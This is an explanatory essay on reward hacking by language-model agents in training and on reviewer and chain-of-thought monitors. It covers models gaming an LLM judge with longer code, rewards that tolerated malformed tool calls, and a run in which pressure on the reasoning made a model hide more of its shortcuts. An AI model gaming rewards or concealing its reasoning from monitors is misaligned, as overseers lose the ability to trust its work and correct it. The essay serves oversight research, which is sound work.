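A reviewer that reads trajectories without affecting the reward can be useful even if it misses many shortcuts. Accuracy matters more if the reviewer's verdict changes the reward, because the agent then gains from any shortcuts the reviewer misses.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task passes 5% of the time and a copied solution passes 70% of the time. If a flagged attempt earns 0, copying earns more on average unless the reviewer catches at least about 93% of copied solutions. If a flagged attempt earns −1 and the reviewer never flags honest attempts, catching about 38% is enough. But if the reviewer also flags 5% of honest attempts, the average reward for honest work falls slightly below zero, and an agent that earns 0 for submitting nothing would do better to give up. Heavy penalties for invalid tests can cause the same problem.

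Agents can also exploit a reviewer's preferences. The Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, using language models to judge the source code and screenshots. The trained models wrote increasingly long code to raise their scores. When a judge saw recordings of the page in use, the models built better pages without this increase in code length.

A lenient reviewer can harm training even without a deliberate shortcut. For office tasks, *Maco-RL* used a reward that depended partly on a language model's judgement and barely penalised badly formatted tool calls. One attempt earned the full reward even though the software had rejected its calls 90 times. Two training steps later, all 256 of the office attempts used for training contained rejected calls, and the reward collapsed. Neither deducting 0.1 for each error nor shortening the attempts prevented another decline. The researchers then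 began ending an attempt with zero reward at the first badly formatted call, and training remained stable for the next 100 steps.

Reviewers can look for shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, since models often discuss them openly there. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could detect a stronger model's reward hacking by reading that model's reasoning, and that this could be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs. Including the monitor in the reward also helped when training put only light pressure on it. Desai and colleagues note that such monitors become less reliable when training optimises against them.

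Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

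The 61% fall is therefore a poor guide to how many shortcuts the model still mentioned. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 89 were mentioned and 11 were not. By the end there would be 126, with 80 mentioned and 46 not. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%, so most of the 61% drop would come from the model writing less about each shortcut.

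Language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that removed this pressure by hiding the reasoning. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure caused the drop in the other run, although the comparison involves only two runs.

The Qwen Team's monitor is less exposed to this problem because it penalises actions, so an agent has to change what it does, not just what it writes, to avoid the penalty. The agent may still switch to actions the monitor doesn't recognise. The designer of a test generator can base penalties on what happens when the tests run, and use the model's reasoning only to look for shortcuts those runs miss.
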